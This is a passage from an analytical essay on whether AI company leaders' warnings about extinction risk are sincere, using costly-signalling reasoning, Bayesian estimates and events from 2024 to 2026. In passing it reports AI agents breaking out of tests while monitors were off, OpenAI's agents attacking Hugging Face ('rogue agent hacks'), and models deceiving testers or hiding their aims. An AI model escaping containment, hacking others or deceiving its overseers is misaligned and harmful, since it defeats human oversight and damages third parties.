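Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks all these stories are clearly false. Part of his evidence is that several leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he joined Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he worked mainly on safety, on a two-person team with Paul Christiano. He worried that more organizations would start developing AI once they saw how powerful it was, and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

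Amodei can't have said these things to sell Claude, because Claude did not exist yet. The dates are less helpful for Altman. He published his "greatest threat" warning about superhuman AI in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal launch but only three months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk, so he may already have been thinking about it. All such statements are also evidence only of what someone believed at the time. A person can become less worried over a decade and keep using the old phrases because others expect it.

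The critics have more trouble explaining what the leaders said in between. If warnings brought in capital, executives should have warned more as they needed more capital. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, shows the opposite. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that it was "going to be great." His September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction, and the only specific drawback it named was changes in the labor market. The next month Amodei published 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer".

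Obsolete's explanation is that growing companies acquire investors, lawyers and regulators, who all prefer a calmer tone. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the laboratories play down the danger. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another page of their online companion, they point out that Altman, testifying to Congress in 2023, listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and children's safety but didn't mention the threat he had put first in 2015.

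The warnings grew louder again in 2026, just as both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a critic may fairly find the timing suspicious. But that year also brought much stronger models and serious accidents, so a worried executive would have spoken up then too.

A better test is what Anthropic told prospective investors. In a video made for them, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and said the company had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business, according to Inquisitr. The registration statement does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that some people inside the company share the concern, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks of all kinds. But companies list risks there so that shareholders can't later sue them for not disclosing them,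 and lawyers would want extinction on the list whether or not anyone expected it. Mowshowitz thinks the filing mentions extinction only briefly and plays down the danger quite a lot to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Anthropic would hardly have buried the risk of extinction in its legal warnings if mentioning it helped to sell shares. Mentioning it doesn't seem to sell subscriptions either. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) reports studying more than seventy television commercials for AI and finding themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Critics can answer that newspapers spread the frightening message for free, so the companies don't need to pay for it. That may be true, but it makes the theory that the warnings are marketing hard to test, since the theory then fits a company whether it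 emphasizes extinction to investors or barely mentions it.

### Why don't more technology companies warn?

If fear sold AI, every company that sells AI would have a reason to spread fear. But Obsolete found that, by the end of 2024, Musk was the only current leader of the largest technology companies who had explicitly said that AI might wipe out humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company gained more from the boom than almost any other, compared AI to a microwave oven.

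Mark Zuckerberg apparently thought warnings about AI were bad for business. According to a book that Obsolete cites, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like his would harm the world.

A commenter on Obsolete's article suggests that the companies may have different strategies. Microsoft could defend open models through one part of its business and benefit from OpenAI's warnings about them through another. A large company with steady profits from advertising or software has much to lose from regulation, while a young company that depends on investors' hopes may gain more from dramatic warnings. So the large companies' silence doesn't prove that warnings are useless to OpenAI or Anthropic. It does suggest that an unworried technology executive following ordinary commercial instincts will usually say that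 AI is wonderful and the risks are manageable.

The capture theory has a similar problem. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. If executives wanted safety rules that would crush small competitors, they should have welcomed it, but Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies may have opposed it because it exempted those competitors by applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company that wanted capture would oppose such a bill and support one that covered every developer.

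Checking for capture means reading each proposal to see who would pay for it. Karpf, who believes that Amodei has a conscience, points to Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to chair, could hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Liability would cost the largest companies a good deal, and regulators wouldn't need their help to design it. An executive who recommends testing rules but says little about liability may be protecting his company from those costs, but he could still think there is a 25% chance of disaster.

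### Are people without a company just as worried?

Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher, and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

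Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the survey four times, starting in 2016. The answers depend a lot on the wording. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on which version of the question they saw. Newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, but the question combines extinction with a permanent loss of power. Someone could answer 50% while expecting nobody to die, if they thought a superintelligence might take control permanently but treat people well. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 round.

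Researchers who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about its future. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. But even with better methods, the survey would have another limitation, because publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make someone good at forecasting events that have never happened.

Those weaknesses matter less for judging the executives' sincerity than for estimating the risk itself. Even if selective replies inflated the result and the true share was a third rather than a half, Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would still be a common opinion in his field, which people can hold without a marketing motive. The survey can't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because Alexander gives no separate figure for company staff. It also can't show that an executive who repeats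 the common opinion believes it.

Alexander's comparison with insiders relies on prominent individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger. Hinton gave a 10% to 50% chance that his invention would destroy humanity. The third winner is LeCun, the skeptic, whose own AI company is worth $3 billion. Alexander adds people who resigned from AI companies and gave up shares, or risked losing them, to speak freely. He picked these people because they support his point, and Hinton had worked at Google until 2023. But they are enough to refute Ball's suggestion that the industry made up the story and everyone else believed it. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall telling Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed likely to increase the danger, which is enough to refute the suggestion too.

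Obsolete quotes an anonymous employee of one of the major companies, who was better placed to compare public and private opinions. The employee had discussed the subject "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and said the concern was usually quite genuine. The employee might be protecting colleagues, but could also have used the anonymity to expose them.

### A sincere belief can also sell

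Critics who accept all this evidence still have a good reply, which is that warnings can help sell AI even if nobody is lying. Serazio writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", since an AI that can wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. He considers Coxon's and Amodei's alarm part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not."

Markets can favor founders whose sincere opinions are good for business, without anybody planning it. If a hundred people with different sincere opinions about AI all wanted to start companies, those who thought it would transform the world, for good or ill, would raise far more money and attract more ambitious engineers than those who thought it would be a minor convenience. Ten years later, the surviving founders would hold dramatic opinions that they had held from the start. The public would hear those opinions because investors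 had chosen the people who held them.

Serazio's reply explains why the warnings are so prominent, but it gives up the original accusation. If the warnings are sincere, the money is a reason to check the arguments and listen to other experts too. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that the danger is the same whether or not discussing it is profitable. A legislator can learn more about whether AI is dangerous by studying AI than by studying Altman's motives.

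### What commercial motives do to the evidence

For someone who does want to know what an executive believes, money weakens both kinds of evidence. Suppose again that 80% of worried leaders and 95% of unworried ones race. Suppose also that 80% of worried leaders warn the public, and that within each group the leaders who warn are as likely to race as the rest. Of 100 worried leaders, 64 then do both. How many unworried leaders do both depends on how many of them find warnings useful. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a leader is worried, then sees that leader race and warn, should end up as follows:

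| Unworried leaders who would warn anyway | Confidence that a leader who races and warns is worried |
|---|---|
| 5% | 93% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 46% |

If warnings had no commercial value, few unworried leaders would issue them, so a warning would be strong evidence of worry even from a company that was racing. If half of unworried leaders would warn for the publicity, an observer would learn very little about a leader's worry from seeing the company both race and warn. If 80% would, the observer should become slightly more doubtful that the leader is worried.

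The evidence suggests one of the lower figures for established technology companies, whose leaders mostly praised AI without raising extinction. The figure could easily be higher for start-ups that depend on investors' hopes. Nobody has measured it, but people who dismiss the warnings as marketing are in effect assuming it is very high.

What a leader said before having a company changes the observer's starting estimate of whether that leader is worried. Suppose an observer reads Amodei's remarks from 2013 and 2017 and becomes 80% confident that he is worried. If half of unworried leaders would warn anyway, seeing him race and hearing him warn should raise that confidence only to 84%.

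## What conduct would still reveal what a developer believes?

A company that races while warning of catastrophe reveals little about its beliefs, because developers have reasons to do both whether or not they are worried. But each rationale for racing applies only in some situations. A developer who races because rivals would build the same AI anyway loses that reason if the rivals stop. One who says that safety research needs the strongest models can't use that rationale to justify skimping on the research.

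Conduct reveals what a developer believes if worried and unworried developers would act differently even when both give the same rationale. Five kinds of evidence come reasonably close to meeting this test, though none is conclusive: what a developer does once its rationale no longer applies, what it gives up, what it does when no one is watching, how it responds to bad news, and how fast and how carefully it builds.

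### Signals that are expensive to fake

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how people can prove something about themselves that nobody can check directly. Suppose able workers are worth $200,000 to an employer over a contract and other workers $100,000, but employers can't tell them apart. College is easier for able workers, so each year costs them the equivalent of $30,000 in fees and effort, compared with $60,000 for the others.

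Employers now offer $200,000 to anyone with a two-year degree and $100,000 to everyone else. An able worker enrolls, because the degree means giving up $60,000 to gain $100,000. A less able worker would have to give up $120,000 for the same gain, so doesn't enroll. The degree separates the two groups even if it teaches them nothing. Its length matters, though, because everyone would take a one-year degree for the same offer and nobody would take a four-year one.

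Economists call the degree a costly signal. It is credible evidence of ability because earning it would not be worthwhile for someone without that ability. Similarly, an AI developer's sacrifice, however large, is credible evidence of a belief only if it would be less worthwhile for a developer who didn't hold that belief.

Suppose a three-month delay would cost either of two AI companies $18 billion and earn it $5 billion worth of goodwill from customers and regulators. One company is worried about a catastrophe and thinks the delay would cut the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point, which it values at $20 billion. The other sees almost no danger and values the reduction at $1 billion. The worried company delays because its total benefit of $25 billion exceeds the cost, while the unworried company would gain only $6 billion and doesn't delay. If the goodwill were worth more than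 $17 billion, both would delay, and an observer couldn't tell from the delay which company was worried.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a government that wants to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They distinguish four kinds of cost, following Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

- Sunk costs, which the sender pays at once whatever it does later
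- Installment costs, which it pays later whatever it does
- Tied hands, which cost it something only if it breaks its word
- Reducible costs, which it pays at once and recovers by keeping its word

They think sunk and installment costs work badly for this purpose, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted than a peaceful one does. The same problem may arise with AI companies. Freedom from regulation might be worth $10 billion to a company that plans to cut corners, but only $2 billion to one that would take the precautions anyway. Suppose a famous safety laboratory cost $5 billion and would secure that freedom for either company, but bring no other benefit. Only the company that planned to cut corners would pay for the laboratory.

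### What does a developer do when its reason for racing goes away?

Suppose 100 worried and 100 unworried developers are all racing, and each says that if it stopped, its rivals would build the same AI anyway. Then the rivals stop, and inspectors confirm it. Sixty worried developers slow down, and so do ten unworried ones, perhaps because training is expensive and nobody is about to overtake them. A developer that slows down is then 86% likely to be worried (60 out of 70), and one that continues at full speed is 69% likely to be unworried (90 out of 130).

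A large lead should have a similar effect. A company two years ahead could spend a year on safety and still finish first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes every precaution if its lead is big enough. An observer should also check how a company uses the computing power it saves by slowing down, since a company that only wanted to cut costs would not use it for safety experiments.

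A developer that has pointed to its rivals for years can give another reason to keep racing once it is ahead. It can cite the patients AI might cure, and it may have believed in both reasons all along. It can also say that its lead is smaller than it looks. Observers would have better evidence if developers named in advance the lead at which they would slow down. If a company named one year in January and two years in June, it would at least have to explain the change.

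### Why did almost everyone stay at Los Alamos?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. That reason lapsed toward the end of 1944, when it became clear that the Germans had given up. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists who had stayed tested the first bomb that July.

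Rotblat told the story in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has published as *Rotblat Account*. From conversations before and after he left, he gathered why others had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people had a social conscience but were a minority. He believed most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

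Nearly everyone stayed on the Manhattan Project, so staying can't show which scientists had feared a German bomb. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 scientists had joined mainly from that fear, and one of them left. Then 299 of the 999 who stayed had joined for that reason, almost the same share as before.

Their staying also doesn't show that they thought the bomb was harmless. Some meant to argue about its use later, and those who wanted to end the war with Japan had a new reason to build it. It does show that by 1945 most of them had reasons to continue other than the German threat, which may have brought them to New Mexico.

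If AI developers resemble the scientists at Los Alamos, far fewer than 60 of the 100 worried ones would slow down when their rivals stopped. Suppose only five of them did, and no unworried developer did. An observer who saw a developer continue would then become only slightly more confident that it was unworried, going from 50% to 51%, while seeing one slow down would be close to proof that it was worried.

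Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos also caused him trouble and was hard to interpret. The intelligence chief there had a thick file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to Soviet-held Poland. Rotblat showed that the accusation was false, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box containing all his research notes and letters then disappeared on the way to New York. Anyone who judged his beliefs from what they saw in 1944 would have got them wrong, and if anybody else left for the same reason, they may have had to hide it too. Coxon, by contrast, could publish his reasons for leaving Anthropic on the day he resigned.

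Even Rotblat took a long time to act. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shocked him by remarking over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had also come to doubt that the Germans could be first. But *Joseph Rotblat*, an article about his life, quotes him as saying he went on working because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Because the rival was Hitler, even a small chance was enough to keep him working. Forty years later, he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. A worried AI developer with a long lead could likewise say that China might find a shortcut, and nobody could easily prove it wrong.

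The comparison is not exact. The scientists worked in wartime under military security, and each could tell himself that the project would go on without him. The head of a leading AI company has much less of that excuse.

### What would an unworried developer refuse to give up?

If the company with the most computing power campaigned for a legal limit on the size of training runs, that would be evidence that it believes in catastrophic risk. The limit would take away its main advantage, so an unworried company in its position would oppose the law. Support from a small competitor would be much weaker evidence, because the competitor would gain from the law.

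A company can safely support a bill it expects to fail, or appear to sacrifice something it was going to lose anyway. ABC News reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts. An unworried company would normally want the money sooner, but OpenAI had already been planning to list in 2027 or sooner, so it may have given up very little.

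*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the further problem that a signal's meaning can shift as people respond to perverse incentives. If newspapers praised every company that delayed a model for safety, companies would soon learn to announce launch dates they never meant to keep.

The same reasoning applies to executives' own money. Selling shares is weak evidence of whether a founder fears extinction, but spending money to reduce the risk is more informative. Suppose a founder worth $10 billion gives $2 billion to groups that campaign for strict limits on all AI companies, including the founder's own. If the groups succeed, the founder's remaining shares will probably lose value too. A founder who wasn't worried and only wanted to seem generous could avoid that loss by giving the money to a hospital instead.

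Even a $2 billion gift can be a small sacrifice, since a founder with $8 billion left will not have to live differently. Patell and Guest point out that if powerful AI makes the world much richer, sums that look enormous today may come to seem trivial, so a founder who expects that may not mind giving the money away now. If an engineer with a mortgage gave up a year's pay, that could be stronger evidence of belief.

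### What does a developer do when nobody is watching?

Companies want to look careful in public whether or not they are worried. Two companies might each test a new model for three months before releasing it. One gives the model free access to the company's own servers on the day training ends. The other restricts and monitors the model from the start, even though customers and regulators will never know. The second company took precautions that earn it no goodwill, so it probably thinks the model could do harm.

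However, that harm might be ordinary. A company could lock down its servers because it fears losing trade secrets. Carelessness is also hard to distinguish from disbelief. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's monitors were not running on the tests from which its agents broke out in July 2026. But a company could fear catastrophe and still fail to run its monitors because it is badly organized.

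Outsiders usually learn about private conduct late, through leaks, lawsuits and accident reports. Private messages can also be meant to persuade, as Altman's 2015 message to Musk was, and executives who have been through one lawsuit may write every email expecting another. A company that gives outside evaluators access like an employee's makes its private conduct easier to see, but it then knows it is being watched. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a summary of research on signals in AI policy, notes that openness can conflict with privacy and security. For example, publishing every detail of a company's defenses would make them easier for thieves to get past.

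### How does a developer take bad news?

Suppose a worried developer puts the risk at 20%, an unworried one puts it at 0.1%, and each would stop if its estimate went above 30%. Each developer's model then fails a safety test that a dangerous model is four times as likely to fail as a safe one. The worried developer now puts the risk at 50% and stops. The unworried developer puts it at only 0.4% and carries on, perhaps after adjusting the model until it passes the test.

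But a halt doesn't show how high the developer's estimate was, since the founders who estimated 2% and 20% would both have stopped after such an alarm.

A developer's beliefs show most clearly in its response to news that is frightening but good for business, such as the discovery that a new model is far better at AI research than anyone had expected. An unworried company would hurry to use the model, while a worried one would want to know what else it had underestimated. Much bad news about safety is also bad for business, and the response to it reveals less because even an unworried company would act. Any company would withdraw a model that attacked its customers' computers.

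A company can avoid bad news by not running the tests that might produce it, so an observer should ask what it chose to test for. A very worried company may also hardly react to a bad test result, because it expected one. If its leaders already thought that models would deceive their testers, another case of deception gives them little reason to change their plans. They could show this with a prediction they wrote down beforehand.

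### How fast, and with how much care?

A rationale may require a company to build frontier AI, but it seldom requires the company to go as fast as possible. Suppose a company says it has to stay within three months of the leader to have any influence on safety. If it is six months ahead of its rivals and still speeding up, its rationale doesn't explain the extra speed. Money or the wish to win might explain it, or the company may have another rationale it hasn't mentioned.

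Observers can also compare how much companies put into safety. Suppose two companies are racing, and one gives safety 20% of its computing power and staff while the other gives it 2%. Both may say they have to race, but the second has chosen to devote a tenth as large a share of its resources to safety.

The main weakness of safety spending as evidence is that it can include methods that make models easier to sell, which an unworried company would also pay for. Spending on work with little commercial use, such as studying how a model might hide its aims from its makers, is a better guide. Even then, low spending may mean only that the company's leaders think such research is hopeless.

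Announcements rarely contain enough detail to show what a developer believes. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that training was still on hold, while smaller runs and all its products continued. To judge how much OpenAI had given up, an observer would need to know what share of its computing power the paused work would have used, and what it did with that power instead.

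### What each rationale predicts

Developers who worry about catastrophic risk would not all act alike if they had different reasons for racing. The table shows roughly what to expect from each if it is sincere and able to act on its beliefs.

| Situation | Worried, and thinks others will build it anyway | Worried, and thinks safety work needs frontier models | Worried, but thinks the benefits justify some risk | Unworried |
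|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a large lead | Uses much of the lead to slow down | Slows down to study the models it has | Slows down while research is cutting the risk quickly | Keeps going, or slows down to save money |
| A binding rule would cost it money | Supports the rule if it also binds rivals | Supports the rule if researchers can still study strong models | Supports safety rules but opposes long delays | Opposes the rule unless it hurts rivals more |
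| It could offer to stop if others do | Makes the offer and works to bring it about | Makes the offer once models are strong enough to learn from | Offers a short pause | May make the offer, but does little to bring it about |
| Its leaders have money to give away | Pay for work on treaties and inspection | Pay for safety research outside the company | Pay for medical and safety research | Give to unrelated causes, or keep it |
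| It gets bad news about the risk | Warns rivals and seeks a joint pause | Delays the next model to find the cause | Accepts a somewhat longer delay | Fixes whatever customers would notice |
| It divides up computing power and staff | Gives safety all it can without falling behind | Gives safety a large share | Gives safety more if the research is working | Gives safety what customers and the law require |

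The developer who thinks the benefits justify some risk is the hardest to distinguish from an unworried one. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but thinks that every month of delay means millions of deaths will oppose a long pause and may hardly slow down even when ahead. Commercial pressure makes the developers in the table even harder to tell apart. A company that can't pay for its computing contracts without new investors may act like an unworried one in most of these situations, whatever its founders believe.

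Several pieces of evidence can still be strong together. If a worried developer is three times as likely as an unworried one to do each of three independent things, seeing all three multiplies the odds that the developer is worried by 27, which raises an observer's confidence from 50% to 96%. But if the company did all three as part of one publicity campaign, they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

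### Promises that depend on somebody else

Offering to stop if others do is popular because it can be very cheap. Suppose an unworried company promises to stop if China stops. Stopping would cost it hundreds of billions of dollars, while breaking its word would cost it $20 billion in lost reputation, so if China did stop, the company would break its promise. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of China stopping, the promise has an expected cost of $200 million, and the good publicity may well be worth more. If the chance were 50%, the expected cost would be $10 billion, and the company probably wouldn't make the promise.

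A conditional promise doesn't show whether a company is worried about catastrophic risk if the condition is never met. An unworried company can make the same promise as a worried one without meaning it, and neither will ever have to act on it.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that the last stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

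OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it was a nonprofit and AGI seemed far away, and the promise may have helped attract researchers who cared about safety. It also let OpenAI decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close to success it was, and left the details to be settled case by case. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, or a little longer. If OpenAI's leaders had believed him and trusted Anthropic's values, they might have thought the promise was close to taking effect, but they could just as easily have replied that Anthropic was not ahead.

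By then, keeping the promise would have been very expensive, so doing so would have been strong evidence of what OpenAI believed. That April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of commitments. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compares the new list with the charter and finds no mention of stepping aside in it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He doesn't specify what would begin or end such a period.

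The old promise may still be in force. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its for-profit company to adopt the charter. In September 2026, the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and explain how it would carry it out.

Leaving out the clause doesn't prove that Altman has stopped worrying. His new principles emphasize keeping power out of the hands of a few companies, and combining two leading AI projects would concentrate it. Patell and Guest also warn that a signal can lose its value because the people in charge are replaced or change their minds. The promises OpenAI's leaders were willing to make in 2018 are weak evidence of what its leaders believed eight years later, including those who were already in charge in 2018.

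OpenAI has made another conditional promise in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The company says it will stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. But Not For Private Gain found that this promise is missing from the narrower framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53, which carries penalties for violations. An unworried company would keep its most expensive promises where nobody could enforce them, but even a worried company would probably do the same if it let its lawyers write the legally binding version.

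### "You could just slow down"

Hassabis and Amodei discussed their preferred pace at Davos in January 2026. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis expected human-level AI in perhaps five to ten years. He said that it might be good to go slightly slower than even that, so that society could get this right, but that it would require coordination. Amodei, who expected human-level AI much sooner, said that he preferred Hassabis's timeline and asked why they couldn't slow down to it.

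Beddoes replied, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to have. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

An unworried executive could have said all of this, because wishing for more time commits him to nothing. The request for a chip ban is also weak evidence, since the ban would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Amodei did publicly commit himself to a prediction that people could hold him to. If a ban took effect and Chinese developers fell well behind, observers could see whether he and Hassabis slowed down. That test depends on the US government, however, which was then allowing chip sales.

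*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant slower growth. ABC News pointed out that any of them could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on the others joining in and, to some extent, on government regulation. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026) raised the possibility that the move was a "strategic retreat" rather than a safety pause.

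When four companies each say they will slow down if the other three do, all four conditions can be met at once. Even if all four companies are sincere, they still need a way to check on one another and a way to deal with competitors who haven't joined, above all in China. An insincere company would be happy to leave the checking unresolved, so the effort a company puts into checking is better evidence of what it believes than its offer to slow down.

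Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* describes what a checkable agreement would need. Developers would test each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would resume only after finding the problem and meeting agreed safety standards. An auditor could have the right to read documents and interview staff, and employees could report violations.

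Alaga and Schuett's scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract among the companies, a shared auditor or the law. They don't say exactly what should count as failing, and they consider defining it one of the hardest parts. If a company set the pass mark before knowing its next model's score, it would give up the freedom to reinterpret its promise later, a freedom that an unworried company would want to keep.

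Competition law gives companies an excuse for not agreeing to a joint pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that US authorities could treat such a pause as an illegal restriction of output, and that even the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies. A company that sincerely believed in catastrophic risk would try to remove this obstacle. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what safety coordination the law allows. But a company that only wanted to limit competition would also want permission to coordinate with its rivals.

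Money could make these promises harder to fake. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment. AI companies could do the same. If each of the four deposited $50 billion, a company that meant to keep its word would lose only the use of the money for a while, but one that meant to cheat would expect to lose all of it. However, the deposit would have to be larger than the profit from cheating. A company that expected to gain a trillion dollars by reaching superintelligence first would still expect to come out ahead after losing $50 billion.

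## What do the pauses, delays and resignations since 2024 show?

Since 2024, AI companies have interrupted training, held back models and rewritten their safety policies, and a few employees have resigned, probably giving up shares. No company has put $50 billion in escrow behind a promise to slow down. To judge what each event shows about belief in catastrophic risk, an observer can ask whether worried and unworried people would have acted differently. The answer depends on what they gave up, what they did when unobserved, how they responded to bad news, how carefully they built their systems, and whether they slowed down once their reason for racing had weakened.

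The estimates below are rough. Each is for an observer who starts out 50% confident that a person or company is worried about catastrophic risk, then learns of a single event.

### A resignation that put $1.7 million at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, and he said they made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox exposed them that May, so he kept the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

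Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024 suggests that he feared a catastrophe, since an unworried employee could have signed and kept their equity. He also told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. His refusal could also have been an objection to the secrecy. If 10% of worried leavers would refuse to sign, compared with 0.5% of unworried ones, an observer who started at even odds should become about 95% confident that he was worried. Jan Leike's departure was a weaker signal because he could expect to be well paid when he moved to Anthropic in May 2024.

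Kokotajlo's resignation provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders were worried about catastrophic risk. He left because he distrusted how they would behave, and they could have behaved badly because they didn't believe in the risk, because they were reckless, or because they sincerely feared Google.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while its competitors kept going. The company also argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. According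 to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The company's stated reason for dropping the policy is the replacement argument, and a worried company that accepted this argument would never have had much reason to pause alone. An unworried company would also want to escape a burdensome promise, especially once its models were good enough for the promise to matter. But nobody outside could enforce the old policy, so an unworried company could have kept it and interpreted it loosely, which would have attracted less criticism than openly dropping it.

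Suppose 85% of unworried companies and 65% of worried ones would drop such a promise when it was about to constrain them. The observer's confidence that Anthropic is worried should then fall from 50% to about 43%. Dropping the promise is better evidence about how reliable Anthropic's commitments are than about whether it is worried, since a company that has dropped one commitment under competitive pressure might drop another.

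### Anthropic holds back a model

Two months later, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

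Anthropic's concern about the danger had some basis. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model while competing hard for business customers.

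An unworried company might have made the same choice. If criminals had used the model to rob a bank, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and angry regulators a few months before selling its shares. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell also attracts publicity, and a company that is short of computing power loses less by limiting access. Even if the company sincerely feared cyberattacks, that doesn't mean it feared extinction. The decision should raise the observer's confidence to perhaps 55%.

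### Eleven hundred signatures

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed less serious incidents of their own. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, were among those who signed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours of its publication.

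An employee takes very little risk by signing a letter that their employer supports. Signing also didn't commit anyone to slow down, because the letter asked for a mechanism that did not yet exist. If half of employees are worried, and 60% of the worried and 30% of the unworried would sign under those conditions, a signer is 67% likely to be worried. The companies' endorsements should barely change an observer's view of them, because they had just had an embarrassing month and needed to look responsible.

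The letter may still have changed what the companies did. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited it with the training pauses both companies announced over the next few weeks. One was Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped that next time the companies would act before an accident.

### The summer pauses

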